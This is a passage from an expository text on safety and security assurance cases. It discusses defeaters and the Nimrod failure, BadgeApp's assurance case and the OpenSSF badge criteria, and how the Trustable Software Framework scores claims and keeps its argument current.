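A diagram can make both kinds of error harder to see. Tim Kelly, whose argument patterns appeared in the infusion pump example, warned in 2008 against putting the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a box and citing the hazard log as evidence. On the Nimrod, anyone who followed such a reference would have found that 40 percent of the hazards were open. Kelly also thought that people were too easily dazzled by large, colourful diagrams, and Haddon-Cave had seen some that covered a whole wall.

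### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

The fallacies are general, so a reviewer also needs to look for defeaters specific to the argument about this aircraft. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

Writing a defeater as an exception beginning with "unless" often helps. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. They found that several defeaters in published work were too vague to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work."

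In eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, authors list the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters. They try to remove each one by showing that it is false or by changing the system so that it no longer applies. Confidence in the claim grows as defeaters are removed, so more evidence of a kind they already have may add nothing. Another thousand uneventful Nimrod flights, for example, would not have shown that the insulation was free of gaps.

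Take the claim that the risk from H73 was tolerable. The authors could have supported it by arguing that leaks were rare, that the duct was seldom hot, that insulation covered it, and that a suppression system would put out any fire. A reviewer using eliminative argumentation might have produced this list:

| Reason for doubt | What it attacks | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel that overflows during refuelling may enter the bay. | The claim | Review earlier overflows and trace where the fuel went |
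| Couplings may leak more often than stated. | The evidence | Count the leaks in maintenance records |
| The duct may be hot during flight. | The evidence | Ask aircrew when they use it |
| The insulation may have gaps. | The evidence | Inspect each aircraft |
| The bay may have no suppression system. | The evidence | Look inside |
| An insulated duct may still ignite fuel. | The inference | Measure its surface temperature and compare it with the fuel's ignition temperature |

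Investigation would have confirmed at least the first five of the six doubts. The authors could not then have defended the "tolerable" rating without changing the aircraft or the way crews flew it. Keeping hot air out of the duct during flight would have dealt with three of the doubts: the hot duct, the gaps in its insulation and the risk that an insulated duct could ignite fuel. Crews would have lost the extra air conditioning, but the change would have reduced the danger from any fuel in the bay, including fuel from a source that nobody had thought of.

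That last advantage matters because a list of defeaters can be incomplete. If the reviewer had not thought of refuelling and the ministry had fitted better couplings, the count of removed doubts would have gone up while the most likely source of the fuel remained. Counting also gives every doubt equal weight, although the fault behind a single doubt may be enough to destroy an aircraft.

The search also has no natural end. Someone could ask whether the person who inspected the insulation missed a gap, and then whether the person who checked the inspection was competent. Rushby accepts that authors have limited resources to explore a potentially infinite range of things that could go wrong, and thinks it reasonable for them to match their effort to the risk.

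### Keeping a record of the doubts

Gohar and colleagues point out that teams record defeaters in different ways, often without the reason for raising or dismissing them, and those reasons are lost when staff leave. A later reviewer can't tell whether the team dealt with a doubt or forgot it.

To find out what a good record should contain, the researchers reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and on documentation in related fields. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and then settled their differences. The resulting 16 criteria include recording who raised a doubt, which version of the system it applies to, what risk remains and what should prompt another look.

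The resulting Defeater Card is a form with an identifier, a date, a version and a status, followed by six questions:

- What claim or evidence does the defeater challenge, and how did someone discover it?
- Why does it matter, and what assumptions lie behind it?
- Who raised or examined it, and with what expertise or tools?
- When does it occur?
- Where in the system, and under what conditions, does it apply?
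- How will the team reduce or monitor it, and what risk will remain?

A card for the Nimrod overflow could have listed air-to-air refuelling as the trigger and the dry bay as the location. It could also have cited the earlier overflows to show a reviewer that the risk was real.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a drone and a molecular program. The drone flies beyond its operator's sight and combines radar, a camera and signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. Its safety argument assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, poor calibration can make the combined system amplify the sensors' shared errors, so that it switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. In the molecular program, DNA strands carry out the logic, and the defeater was that changes in reaction speed could upset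 the order of events.

The drone card shows the value of the form by stating an assumption that the original argument left implicit. But its proposed remedy, stopping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, would do nothing about the radar clutter that the card lists as another cause. The card also gives the challenged claim a different number from the one in the accompanying text. In a large safety case, a mistake like that could send a reviewer to the wrong part, so someone has to check the cards too.

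These two trials show that the form can be filled in for different kinds of system, but not that it helps reviewers find more problems or make better decisions. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems, but leave studying how other people use them to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones to make a case look robust.

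The Nimrod safety case already listed hazard H73 as "open", but the people who approved the case either did not read the reports or did not act on them. A better format for the case would have helped only if someone had been required to read it and had the authority to refuse approval. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines provide for a dissent report, and language models can now help to look for defeaters, but someone still has to act on the dissent or the defeaters found.

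### The objection that safety cases encourage bias

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. On this view, authors struggle to find defeaters because the task leads them to look for evidence of safety.

The Nimrod supports her objection. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case may even have been worse than none at all, because, according to the UK government's manual, a false statement that the bay had fire suppression could have discouraged anyone from looking more closely at the risk of a fire there.

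Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep using safety cases, but to write them in-house and call them "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles: the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. In a December 2009 statement titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The government's manual still calls them safety cases, however.

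"Home-grown" means that people close to a system should write its safety case. Haddon-Cave particularly objected to outside consultants writing about an aircraft they had never examined. But familiarity with the Nimrod would not have corrected the belief that it was "safe anyway", and the people who knew the aircraft best may have held that belief most strongly. Independent reviewers were therefore also necessary, but the Nimrod's reviewers failed too.

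Leveson also said that the requirement to produce a safety case is itself a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson, a risk consultant who reviewed her paper, replied that this is true only in a narrow, academic sense. He added that regulators often combine detailed rules with broader goals, as Lord Cullen recommended after the Piper Alpha disaster. The Nimrod shows why the combination is useful. A rule requiring fire detection wherever fuel pipes run close to a hot duct could have exposed the problem in the dry bay, however biased the safety case's writers were.

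In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, where much of the method originated, reply to the critics. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that people only ever write a safety case at the end of development. That is a fair answer about the method in general, though work on the Nimrod safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk that deserves serious consideration. Hawkins's own procedure is meant to reduce that risk through a search for challenges after every level of the argument.

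Habli and colleagues also concede that little serious research has examined whether the money and effort that go into a safety case would do more for safety elsewhere. They add that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and that reports of success on large projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan (2016) reviewed practice across several industries and also noted criticism that safety cases lacked evidence of effectiveness as a tool for regulators. Habli and colleagues answer that weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none, and that most other safety activities have the same problem. Their concession is more credible because all three have spent years developing and promoting safety cases.

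The Nimrod can't settle the question either. It shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, and Haddon-Cave believed that a good one would have saved the aircraft. But nobody can compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical fleet whose engineers spent the £400,000 on inspections instead.

Habli and colleagues propose a study comparing three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that the DO-178C guidelines require. Researchers would first examine whether each helped engineers to understand and control the software's part in hazards, and then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but might prevent some of those events in an unmanned aircraft that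 taxis by itself. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

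## An open-source web application: a security case written by its programmers

BadgeApp is a web application where open-source projects report how well they follow good development practice. Projects that meet the criteria can display a badge. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, runs BadgeApp. Its developers keep an assurance case for it in a text file, docs/assurance-case.md, in the same public repository as the code. Anyone can read it online, unlike the full Nimrod safety case, which was on a single terminal.

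The BadgeApp developers' argument is about security, so it deals with leaked email addresses and altered records rather than injuries. Much of the method also applies to safety cases. Wheeler (2018), in *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, points out that security and safety both depend on how the whole system works in its surroundings, so no single component can provide them. Both also require that the system never do certain things, which a test of one situation cannot show. The main difference is that attackers deliberately search for weaknesses, so years without an incident are weaker evidence of security than of safety.

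Wheeler (2019), one of BadgeApp's main developers, quotes long passages from the case. He explains that an assurance case can be hard to start because "there are few public examples".

### The top claim and its branches

In the 2018 version, the top claim is that the "system is adequately secure against moderate threats". The word "moderate" limits the claim, since withstanding attacks by a foreign state would require much more protection. "Adequately" has no numerical threshold, and Wheeler leaves it to the system's stakeholders to agree on what is enough.

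Two claims support the top-level claim. The first is that the developers have identified the security requirements and the software meets them. The second is that they address security in every process of the software's life, from design to maintenance. Wheeler separates the two to avoid repeating arguments that many requirements rely on, such as the choice of a programming language that prevents memory errors. Programmers call this principle "don't repeat yourself".

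| Branch | Main arguments in the 2018 case |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | BadgeApp keeps private data confidential, blocks unauthorised changes and can recover quickly after an attack. |
| Threat model | The developers examined each major component for six kinds of attack, including impersonation, tampering and data leaks. |
| Design principles | They applied eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, such as denying access by default, and added two more. |
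| Common programming errors | They countered 13 kinds of weakness from the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list for web applications, and added protections in case a defect remained. |
| Checks during development | Automated tests run every statement in the program, and other tools search the code for weaknesses. |

A threat model should also identify trust boundaries, the places where data or execution changes its level of trust. The 2018 diagrams have no box for these, but the text describes at least one. BadgeApp encrypts email addresses before storing them and never gives the database the keys, so a thief who copied the database could not read the addresses.

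In the branch on programming errors, where the reasoning is clearest, the developers argue that most vulnerabilities come from common kinds of error, so countering those kinds greatly reduces the risk. But Wheeler gives no figure for "most", and a greatly reduced risk may still be too high. The list of common errors also has to be kept up to date. The developers started from the 2013 edition and later added three items from the 2017 edition.

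The second main claim is largely about how the developers work, and Wheeler acknowledges that a focus on process can distract from results. Test coverage is an example. In 2018 the tests ran 100 percent of the program's statements, more than the 90 percent the project required. But coverage measures only the code that exists, so if a programmer added a page and forgot to check the user's permissions, the tests could still run every line of it. The developers therefore also write "negative tests", which confirm that BadgeApp refuses forbidden actions, but they can only write these for actions they have thought of.

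### From a claim to the code

The claim about email addresses shows how the argument reaches the code:

1. BadgeApp is adequately secure against moderate threats.
2. The developers have identified the security requirements, and the software meets them.
3. BadgeApp keeps non-public data confidential.
4. It reveals an email address only to its owner and to administrators.

To support the fourth claim, the developers list every way in which they think the program can reveal an address:

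- BadgeApp sends each email to one user, sometimes with a copy to an administrator. Even an announcement to all users goes out as separate messages.
- The pages about users show an address only to that user or an administrator.
- A summary of reminders contains addresses, but only administrators can open it.
- The password reset form contains the user's address. Opening it takes a secret code that BadgeApp has emailed to the user, so anyone who can do so can already read that user's email.

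The text lists the files responsible for each and, for the last three, the automated tests. One test is called "should NOT show email address when logged in as another user". A programmer can find it by name, read it and run it within minutes, whereas a reviewer of the Nimrod case would have had to inspect the dry bay of an actual aircraft.

The claim still depends on the list being complete. The developers offer a search command that prints every line of code in which "user" appears somewhere before ".email". This is useful evidence because anyone can repeat the search on the current code. But it would miss a line containing "owner.email", or one that sent a whole user record to the browser without mentioning the address. The named tests might catch the second mistake on the existing user pages, but not on a new page. A stronger test would create a user with a distinctive address, open every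 page as a stranger and look for that address.

### What suits programmers and what prose hides

BadgeApp's developers wrote the case with a text editor and a simple drawing program. Wheeler advises citing evidence by web link or searchable name instead of copying it into the document, so that the document needs fewer edits later. Because the case is in the repository, a programmer can change the code, the test and the matching paragraph in one proposal, and a reviewer can see all three together.

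The security case can lag behind the code. The developers give an example from May 2017, when they added a database setting one day and documented it the next. They require a second person to review all but low-risk changes, and aim to have at least half of all changes reviewed. OpenSSF's *Project graduation application*, which the badge project submitted in May 2026, lists 14 releases in the previous three months. Any of them could have made a sentence in the case false without causing a test to fail.

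A missing step in an argument can also be hard to notice in prose. In one passage the developers argue that users need authorisation to change data. They say that users can change only two kinds of data, about projects and about other users' or their own accounts, and then cite the checks and tests for each kind. Wheeler redrew the passage as a diagram to show the alternative to prose. In the diagram, the claim that users can change nothing else has its own box, with no evidence under it. The claim may well be true, but a reader of the prose could easily take the tests as support for it. Software could find such a gap if the argument were stored as a graph.

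Out-of-date evidence is just as easy to miss, and OpenSSF's badge entry for *BadgeApp* itself has several examples. In January 2025, its silver-level answers listed bcrypt, a method for protecting passwords, as the only cryptography the application used directly. The 2018 assurance case had already described two other methods, both for protecting email addresses.

The gold-level answers in OpenSSF's *BadgeApp* entry were also partly out of date in May 2026. Gold requires tests to cover 80 percent of a program's branches (the alternative paths it can take at each decision) if a free tool can measure this. The developers answered that there was no complete free tool for Ruby, the language they used. The latest event they mentioned was from December 2017, so a reader could not tell whether anyone had checked for a tool again in the following eight years.

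Another gold criterion requires significant contributors from at least two unconnected organisations. The answer placed Wheeler at the Institute for Defense Analyses, but the application from the same month lists him at the Linux Foundation. It also lists maintainers from five organisations, so the project may still meet the criterion, though not for the reason given. The developers had edited the entry again by July and may have corrected some of these answers.

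Wheeler describes a simple colour scheme from an earlier defence project, in which green marked evidence that was complete and adequate, yellow marked unfinished evidence, and red marked evidence that was inadequate, late or missing. BadgeApp doesn't use this scheme. The colours would help with unfinished work, but old evidence would stay green until someone checked it again.

### The badge criterion

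OpenSSF's original series of badges has three levels: passing, silver and gold. Projects need an assurance case for silver and gold. BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program*, a guide for scientific programmers, lists 55 silver criteria, 44 of them compulsory. OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* describes silver as achievable for small projects, so OpenSSF evidently doesn't think an assurance case requires a specialist.

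OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)* states, under the label "assurance_case", that a project "MUST provide an assurance case" to justify "why its security requirements are met". The case must describe the threat model, clearly identify trust boundaries, and argue that the project has applied secure design principles and countered common security weaknesses in its implementation. Developers who answer "Met" must supply a web address.

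Projects certify themselves. BadgeApp's own answer is one sentence that refers readers to docs/security.md, an older location for the file, for the requirements and the case.

OpenSSF uses automated analysis to fill in many answers and block obviously incorrect ones. The badge began under the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation project whose early slides listed further safeguards. The initiative published all answers so that anyone could criticise them, and the Linux Foundation made spot checks and could overrule a project.

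Publication helps only if people examine what is published. In January 2025, BadgeApp's entry stated that nobody outside the project had ever reported a vulnerability in it. This could mean that there were few vulnerabilities to find or that few people had looked for them.

About 11,900 projects had badge entries in September 2026, according to OpenSSF's *11869 Projects*. The May application includes an estimate that 20 percent of participating projects reach the passing level, but no figure for silver. If that rate still applied, at most about 2,400 projects could have held silver, which requires a passing badge. The real number is probably much lower because silver adds so many requirements.

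### What a completed answer shows

The *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Guide*, written for JavaScript projects, calls the badge system "a reliable way to concretely audit and measure" a project's progress. That is reasonable for criteria that software can check. When OpenSSF (2026) ran Scorecard, its automated checker, on BadgeApp's repository in April, the repository got full marks for its security policy because Scorecard found the file and the expected kinds of content. Finding an assurance case in the same way would not show whether its reasoning holds.

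Developers also use the title for very different documents. Roblogic, a small project that provides a template for programmers, opens its case by repeating the criterion almost word for word, then has one section for each of the four required parts. This outline ensures that no required part is left out, but it doesn't show whether the argument is good. Microsoft's *Security Assurance Case and Security Model Executive Summary*, for a set of AI prompting tools, rates categories of protection as "Strong" and counts the controls in each. The count shows what the developers have put in place, but not why it is enough.

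The criterion is still useful. The developers of ONNX, a standard format for machine-learning models, wrote their case to support a badge application. They state that the case doesn't cover the separate programs that run the models, and that they used no established template to identify threats. Without the criterion, they might never have written down these two decisions, which reviewers can now question. A completed answer is therefore fair evidence that there is a document for others to examine, but it does very little to show that the document's argument is sound.

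BadgeApp has earned the badge it manages, and the developers also cite this as evidence in their case, under "Certifications & controls". But a silver badge depends partly on having an assurance case, so at that level the badge and the case partly support each other. This circularity does little harm, because the badge also covers tests, code review and other practices, and the rest of the case doesn't depend on the badge. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat the badge as evidence that the case's argument is good.

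An independent reviewer could judge that quality, but neither silver nor gold requires one. Gold requires a security review within the past five years, which the project may do itself. BadgeApp's developers reviewed their own system and say that this "was not an independent evaluation".

When the developers applied for OpenSSF's "graduated" status in May 2026, they had to address a stricter requirement, a third-party security audit where applicable. The project had not paid for one. It offered its assurance case, its automated tests and checks, and evaluations by two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini. It said the AI evaluations gave a "third-party" perspective. The AI systems may well have found faults that the developers had missed, but the application names no outside person who judged the results. The assurance case cannot replace an audit either, because an auditor would need to check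 its argument.

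## A Linux operating system: an argument stored as a graph and scored

BadgeApp's developers wrote their argument in prose, where an unsupported claim is easy to miss. The software company Codethink stores the argument for its Linux operating system, CTRL OS, as a graph. A program reads the graph and gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. In April and May 2026, the method's users and developers debated what the scores mean on a public mailing list, but did not settle the question.

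The method is the Trustable Software Framework (TSF). Codethink says in *The Trustable Software Framework* that it created TSF because traditional certification suits slower processes with occasional releases. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, now hosts TSF. The framework covers security, reliability and performance as well as safety. A Codethink executive quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International reports a favourable assessment against a functional safety standard. Sam Thursfield, a software engineer who had recently become the CTRL team's leader, writes in *TSF process feedback, part 1* (2026) that CTRL OS was the first project to use TSF and is still its main testing ground.

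### Claims in files, links in a graph

TSF calls a claim a "statement". Each statement is a sentence in its own text file and must be clearly true or false. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* gives "The Trustable project provides tools that are implemented in Python" as a good example and "Trustable should be written in Python" as a bad one, because it is hard to work out what would make the second false.

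The documentation also shows a complete file, named SUN-BRIGHTNESS. It contains:

- the claim, "The Sun is bright"
- references, which point to evidence such as a document or a piece of code
- the name and settings of a validator, a script that scores the claim automatically
- scores from two experts, 0.8 from Neil and 0.6 from Rachel.

A separate file lists the links between claims. Each link runs from a parent claim to a child claim that supports it. In the example, SUN-BRIGHTNESS is the parent and SUN-TEMPERATURE is its child. As in GSN, no chain of links may lead back to its starting point.

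Claims at the top of the graph describe what customers and developers expect of the software. Claims at the bottom are either supported by evidence or unsupported, and TSF's term for the unsupported ones is "assumptions". Its command-line tool, trudag, identifies assumptions automatically. The tool also stores a fingerprint of each claim and link so that it can flag the need for another review after a change.

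But trudag can't check whether a link is valid, so people have to decide. The Eclipse Foundation's *Methodology* warns that nobody can test the argument's logic automatically, the way programmers test code.

### Expert scores and validator scripts

At the bottom of the graph, an expert reads the evidence and scores the claim. *The Trustable Score*, the Eclipse Foundation's official scoring page, defines this score as the probability that the claim is true. It ranges from 0, when the expert is certain the claim is false, to 1, when the expert is certain it is true. A score of 0.5 means the expert has no idea whether the claim is true.

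People tend to be overconfident, so the Eclipse Foundation wants experts to do calibration exercises. When a well-calibrated expert gives many claims a score of 0.9, about nine in ten turn out to be true. The scoring page cites weather forecasting as a field where experts' own probability estimates have proved useful. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but a developer may never learn whether a claim about a rare failure was true.

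A validator replaces or supplements the expert's judgement. In *TSF process feedback, part 2*, Thursfield gives the example "If Foo receives invalid input, it raises an error", where Foo stands for any program. The team's automated tests feed Foo invalid inputs, and the validator turns the proportion of tests that pass into a score. Thursfield considers this a huge improvement on a paper assessment, because the reader can go straight from the report to the test result.

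If a claim has both scores, trudag multiplies them. The expert's score then represents the expert's confidence in the validator. For example, if 90 of 100 tests pass and the expert gives the validator 0.8, the claim scores 0.72.

Thursfield also warns that the tests may not cover every kind of invalid input, the report may be old, and the validator may have a bug. The Eclipse Foundation's own sample validator, a script that is supposed to check how quickly a web server responds, has a bug of this kind. It refers to a variable that it never defines, so Python would stop with an error.

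Correcting the bug would leave a deeper problem in how the sample validator calculates the score. It divides the target time by the actual time, so a server that takes twice as long as allowed scores 0.5. If the claim is that the server meets the target, the score should be 0, because the measurement shows that the claim is false.

The CTRL team's validators return 0 when they cannot fetch their data, and trudag gives 0 to any bottom-level claim that nobody has scored. A reader who sees a 0 therefore has to find out whether the claim is false, unscored or affected by a network fault. Scoring these cases as 0 is at least cautious, because missing evidence never raises a score. Thursfield would like validators to explain in the report why a score is below 1.

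### A configuration file that proved nothing

One claim in the CTRL OS argument was "Configuration of Foo is managed solely via this config file". As evidence, someone had linked to a huge configuration file. The file was relevant, but it showed only that a configuration file existed. Foo might also have taken settings from elsewhere.

Thursfield suggests two better pieces of evidence: the code or documentation that shows where Foo reads its settings, and a link to the place where CTRL OS supplies the file. To support the word "solely", a reviewer would also have to check that the code reads settings from nowhere else, much as BadgeApp's developers had to list every way their program could reveal an email address. A test could help by putting a conflicting setting in another likely place and checking that Foo ignores it.

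The scoring does not catch this kind of mistake. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *trudag.score*, the tool gives 0 to a claim that an expert has scored but that has neither a reference nor a validator result. Any reference prevents the 0, even the useless configuration file. An expert who already knew how Foo worked might have given the claim 0.9, and the report would then have shown a high score beside evidence that did not support it.

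In *TSF process feedback* (2026), Gavin McCall, Codethink's head of functional safety, proposes separating two questions that a single score combines. The first is whether a set of evidence would be convincing if it existed, which an author can answer before running any tests. The second is whether the evidence now exists in sufficient quantity and quality. The configuration file fails on the first question, so collecting more files like it would not help.

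### Combining the scores

Above the bottom level, trudag calculates the scores itself. *The Trustable Score* begins with a simple rule, that a claim's score is the mean of its children's scores. It then gives a fuller one:

s(v) = c(v) × (r(v) + Σ w(v,u) × s(u))

Here s(v) is the score of claim v, and the sum runs over its children, u. The weights, w, are currently equal and add up to 1. The term r is the score of the evidence at the bottom of the graph and is 0 for a claim with children. The term c is completeness, the probability that the children would establish the parent if they were all true.

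Nathan, one of TSF's developers, gives a simpler version of the rule in *TSF process feedback*, where a claim's score is its completeness multiplied by the mean score of its children. Both versions give the same score for any claim with children, and that score is the plain mean when completeness is 1.

The infusion pump shows what the rule can do. Suppose the parent claim is that the pump never exceeds its drug limit, and it has three children:

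- The software refuses any bolus that would take the total over the limit (score 1).
- No run-time error corrupts the recorded total (score 1).
- The software slows or stops the background flow before the total exceeds the limit (score 0).

If completeness is 0.9, the parent scores 0.9 × (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.6, even though the third claim is necessary and the patient can receive an overdose. The current tool, trudag, would score the parent higher, at 0.67. The Eclipse Foundation's *Mathematical Roadmap for the Trustable Score* explains that users can't yet enter completeness separately, so trudag sets it to 1.

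Two obvious alternatives are to take the lowest of the children's scores and to multiply the scores together. The table leaves out completeness, which would scale each result in the same way.

| Children's scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ten children at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 99 children at 1, one at 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

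When every child is necessary, the chance that all of them are true can't exceed that of the least likely one. The minimum is therefore the highest score an author could justify. The mean is usually higher, so it errs towards overconfidence.

The alternatives also have faults. The product is correct only if the children are independent, and two claims that rely on the same faulty test tool are not. The minimum hides progress, because improving nine claims out of ten leaves it unchanged if the tenth is the weakest. Both are also wrong when any one child would be enough to support the parent claim.

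Derek Jones made this last point to the developers in *TSF process feedback*. He wrote that if a claim has two children that each score 0.5, its score should be 0.25 if both have to be true and 0.75 if one is enough, with a more complicated formula if the two are correlated. He then asked how to interpret the mean. One possible answer is that it estimates the share of the children that are true, which is useful for tracking work but is not the probability that the parent is true.

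The mean also depends on how the author divides the argument. If the pump's author split one of the two true claims into two, the plain mean would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 with no change to the pump. Adding an unsupported assumption as a child would lower the mean, so an author who wants a better score has a reason to leave assumptions out. Yet the Eclipse Foundation considers recording assumptions at least as important as recording evidence.

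Thursfield has seen a similar effect in CTRL OS. In *TSF process feedback, part 3*, he imagines two claims under a heading about the software's inputs and 100 under a heading about its behaviour. If the score for one input claim falls from 1 to 0, the top score might drop by 0.25, while the same fall for a behaviour claim might lower it by 0.005. Thursfield says inputs are not at all more important, though a reader could conclude from these drops that they are. He advises readers to "be very wary of taking any meaning from the aggregate scores".

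Jones, in *TSF process feedback, part 3*, suggested a sensitivity analysis to find the claims that most affect the top score. Trudag can already do one, but in Thursfield's example it would rank each input claim as 50 times more influential than a behaviour claim, only because the input claim has fewer neighbours. The analysis measures influence on the score, so an author would still have to work out which failures could hurt someone.

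### Half finished or half believed

The developers also disagreed about the numbers that experts enter at the bottom of the graph. Thursfield gave the example "All documentation is in Git", the system that stores the project's files and their history. If half the documentation is still in Google Docs, an expert recording progress might enter 0.5 because the move is half finished, but an expert recording belief has to enter 0 because the claim is certainly false.

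Jones said the answer was 0, and Nathan and Thursfield (2026, *TSF process feedback, part 2*) agreed. Thursfield added that his team had not always scored claims that way. CTRL's past totals may therefore average some scores that measured progress with others that measured belief, and such an average has no clear meaning.

A later reply in *TSF process feedback, part 2* (2026) shows how much reasonable experts' scores could differ. The claim is "Foo is tested", and 50 of 100 tests pass. One expert might give 1, because Foo has passed some tests. Another might give 0.5, because half the tests fail. A third might go lower, because 100 tests are too few. Much of this disagreement comes from the claim, which doesn't say what counts as tested. If the claim were "Foo passes all 100 tests in the release suite", the experts would agree on a score of 0, because some of the tests fail.

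Other TSF users also differ on what an expert's score means. score-json's *Concept*, written for a software project that uses TSF, follows the official definition and treats the score as a probability. tsftemplate's *Following one quality item through the process*, a guide for new users, instead has experts score how much a claim would contribute to the quality goal if it were true. On that reading, a claim that is certainly true could score 0.2 because it contributes little to the goal.

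Thursfield concluded that each team should agree on what its scores mean. Jones replied that scores would then differ between teams and be useful only as an indicator of a team's progress, which is not their purpose. Jones is right about comparisons between projects, because a customer choosing between two operating systems could learn nothing from scores of 0.8 and 0.7 without knowing how each team had arrived at them.

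### Which way a link points

In the official model, a link from parent to child means that the parent implies the child, so the child is necessary for the parent but may not be sufficient. For the kettle in the first example, "the kettle is safe" implies "the heater switches off in a dry kettle". This doesn't help the author much, because showing that the heater switches off doesn't show that the kettle is safe. A user might still be able to touch a live part.

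Nathan objected that an implication in this direction "does no argumentative work". An author starts with evidence at the bottom and wants to learn about the claim at the top, so the reasoning has to run upwards. The official direction, in which the parent implies the child, can only show that the parent is false, which it does when the child is false. The pump's parent claim would then score 0, not 0.6.

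The proposed fix, merge request 596, would reverse the implication, so that if all the children are true, the parent must be true. In symbols, the rule would change from "A → B₁, A → B₂ and so on" to "(B₁ and B₂ and … Bₙ) → A". GSN already works this way, and so does the Eclipse Foundation's own mathematical roadmap, which defines a proof as a set of claims that together imply a conclusion. Implication had run in both directions in the official documents.

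The fix would make reviewers ask whether the parent could still be false if every child were true. For the kettle, it could be, unless the children cover every hazard. A person would still have to make that judgment, because the claims are in ordinary English. The fix would also bring TSF closer to the proof-like strictness that Rushby wants.

It also would not fix the scoring unless the developers changed the formula as well. If a parent depends on all its children, one false child leaves it unsupported, but the mean can still be high. The Eclipse Foundation's *Release Notes*, up to version 0.4.1, list no change to the meaning of links or to the use of the mean.

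In *TSF process feedback*, Nathan thinks the trouble began when TSF gained a score. He describes two kinds of framework. One is flexible and presents claims and evidence for readers to interpret. The other requires a logically valid argument and can then determine whether the conclusion holds. TSF began as the first kind, but the score led people to expect the second. He doubts that a compromise between the two would be satisfactory.

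### Can a number express confidence?

TSF is one of many attempts to calculate confidence in an assurance case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the existing techniques, their proponents' claims and the supporting evidence. Proponents had seldom tested a technique in a controlled experiment or against historical cases. Most offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer.

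Graydon and Holloway then showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. Their study came years before TSF's first release in October 2024, but the pump's score of 0.6 is implausible in the same general way.

The Eclipse Foundation's roadmap says that a higher score does not necessarily mean a claim is more likely to be true, and that two claims with equal scores may not be equally likely. The Foundation expects long-term trends in scores to follow changes in an organisation's confidence, and suggests a statistical study of whether scores are related to the success or failure of projects. Until someone does that study, the expectation is untested. An organisation's confidence can also be misplaced, as it was with the Nimrod.

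Nathan told the mailing list that the score has no "meaning" as a probability but is still useful as an indicator. It generally goes up when the evidence is good and down when it isn't, so it can help a team decide where to look next. Kaspar Matas, who leads the TSF project, agreed in *TSF process feedback, part 4* that aggregate scores may have little value if a project is unclear about how it manages its graph. He added that the score should not drive how people use TSF.

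Jones didn't think users would be so careful, and warned that managers would use a single number "whether you like it or not". In *TSF process feedback*, Paul Sherwood (2026) agreed and counted himself among those managers, but maintained that the numbers were not entirely meaningless and that the developers wanted to improve them.

The risk is greater if the people writing the safety case lack safety training. They could take a score of 0.6 to mean that the pump is 60% safe, whereas a specialist might look for the false claim. In a later message in *TSF process feedback* (2026), Sherwood said he believed some organisations had already delegated safety cases to people without this training, with or without help from language models.

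Jones also suggested letting users choose their own formula, and Sherwood expected TSF to allow this eventually. An author could then multiply the children's scores where every child is necessary and use another rule where any one child is enough. But the author would first have to record which case applies at each step, and trudag's links don't yet include that information.

McCall described traditional requirements management, which needs no probabilities. A reviewer looks at a requirement and the lower-level requirements that are supposed to satisfy it. If they don't cover it, or one of them has no role, the reviewer records a defect. Engineers measure progress by the number of defects still open. For the pump, the report would show one open defect, the missing limit on the background flow, and a reader could go straight to it. But the total, like a count of defeaters, gives every defect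 equal weight.

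## The same operating system: keeping the case true when the code changes

Codethink releases a new version of CTRL OS every month, and any change to the code could make a claim in the assurance case false. The case is in the same Git repository as the code, so the team can check the claims on every change. In April 2026 Sam Thursfield, the team's leader, described how they do this and how much work it takes in *TSF process feedback, part 4*.

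### One change, step by step

Suppose that one claim is "Every critical process has a time limit", and that its evidence is the configuration file that sets the limits. An expert has read the file and scored the claim 0.9. An engineer now changes one limit from 10 milliseconds to 20. The claim and numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones Thursfield describes:

1. The engineer submits the edit as a merge request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main version of the code.
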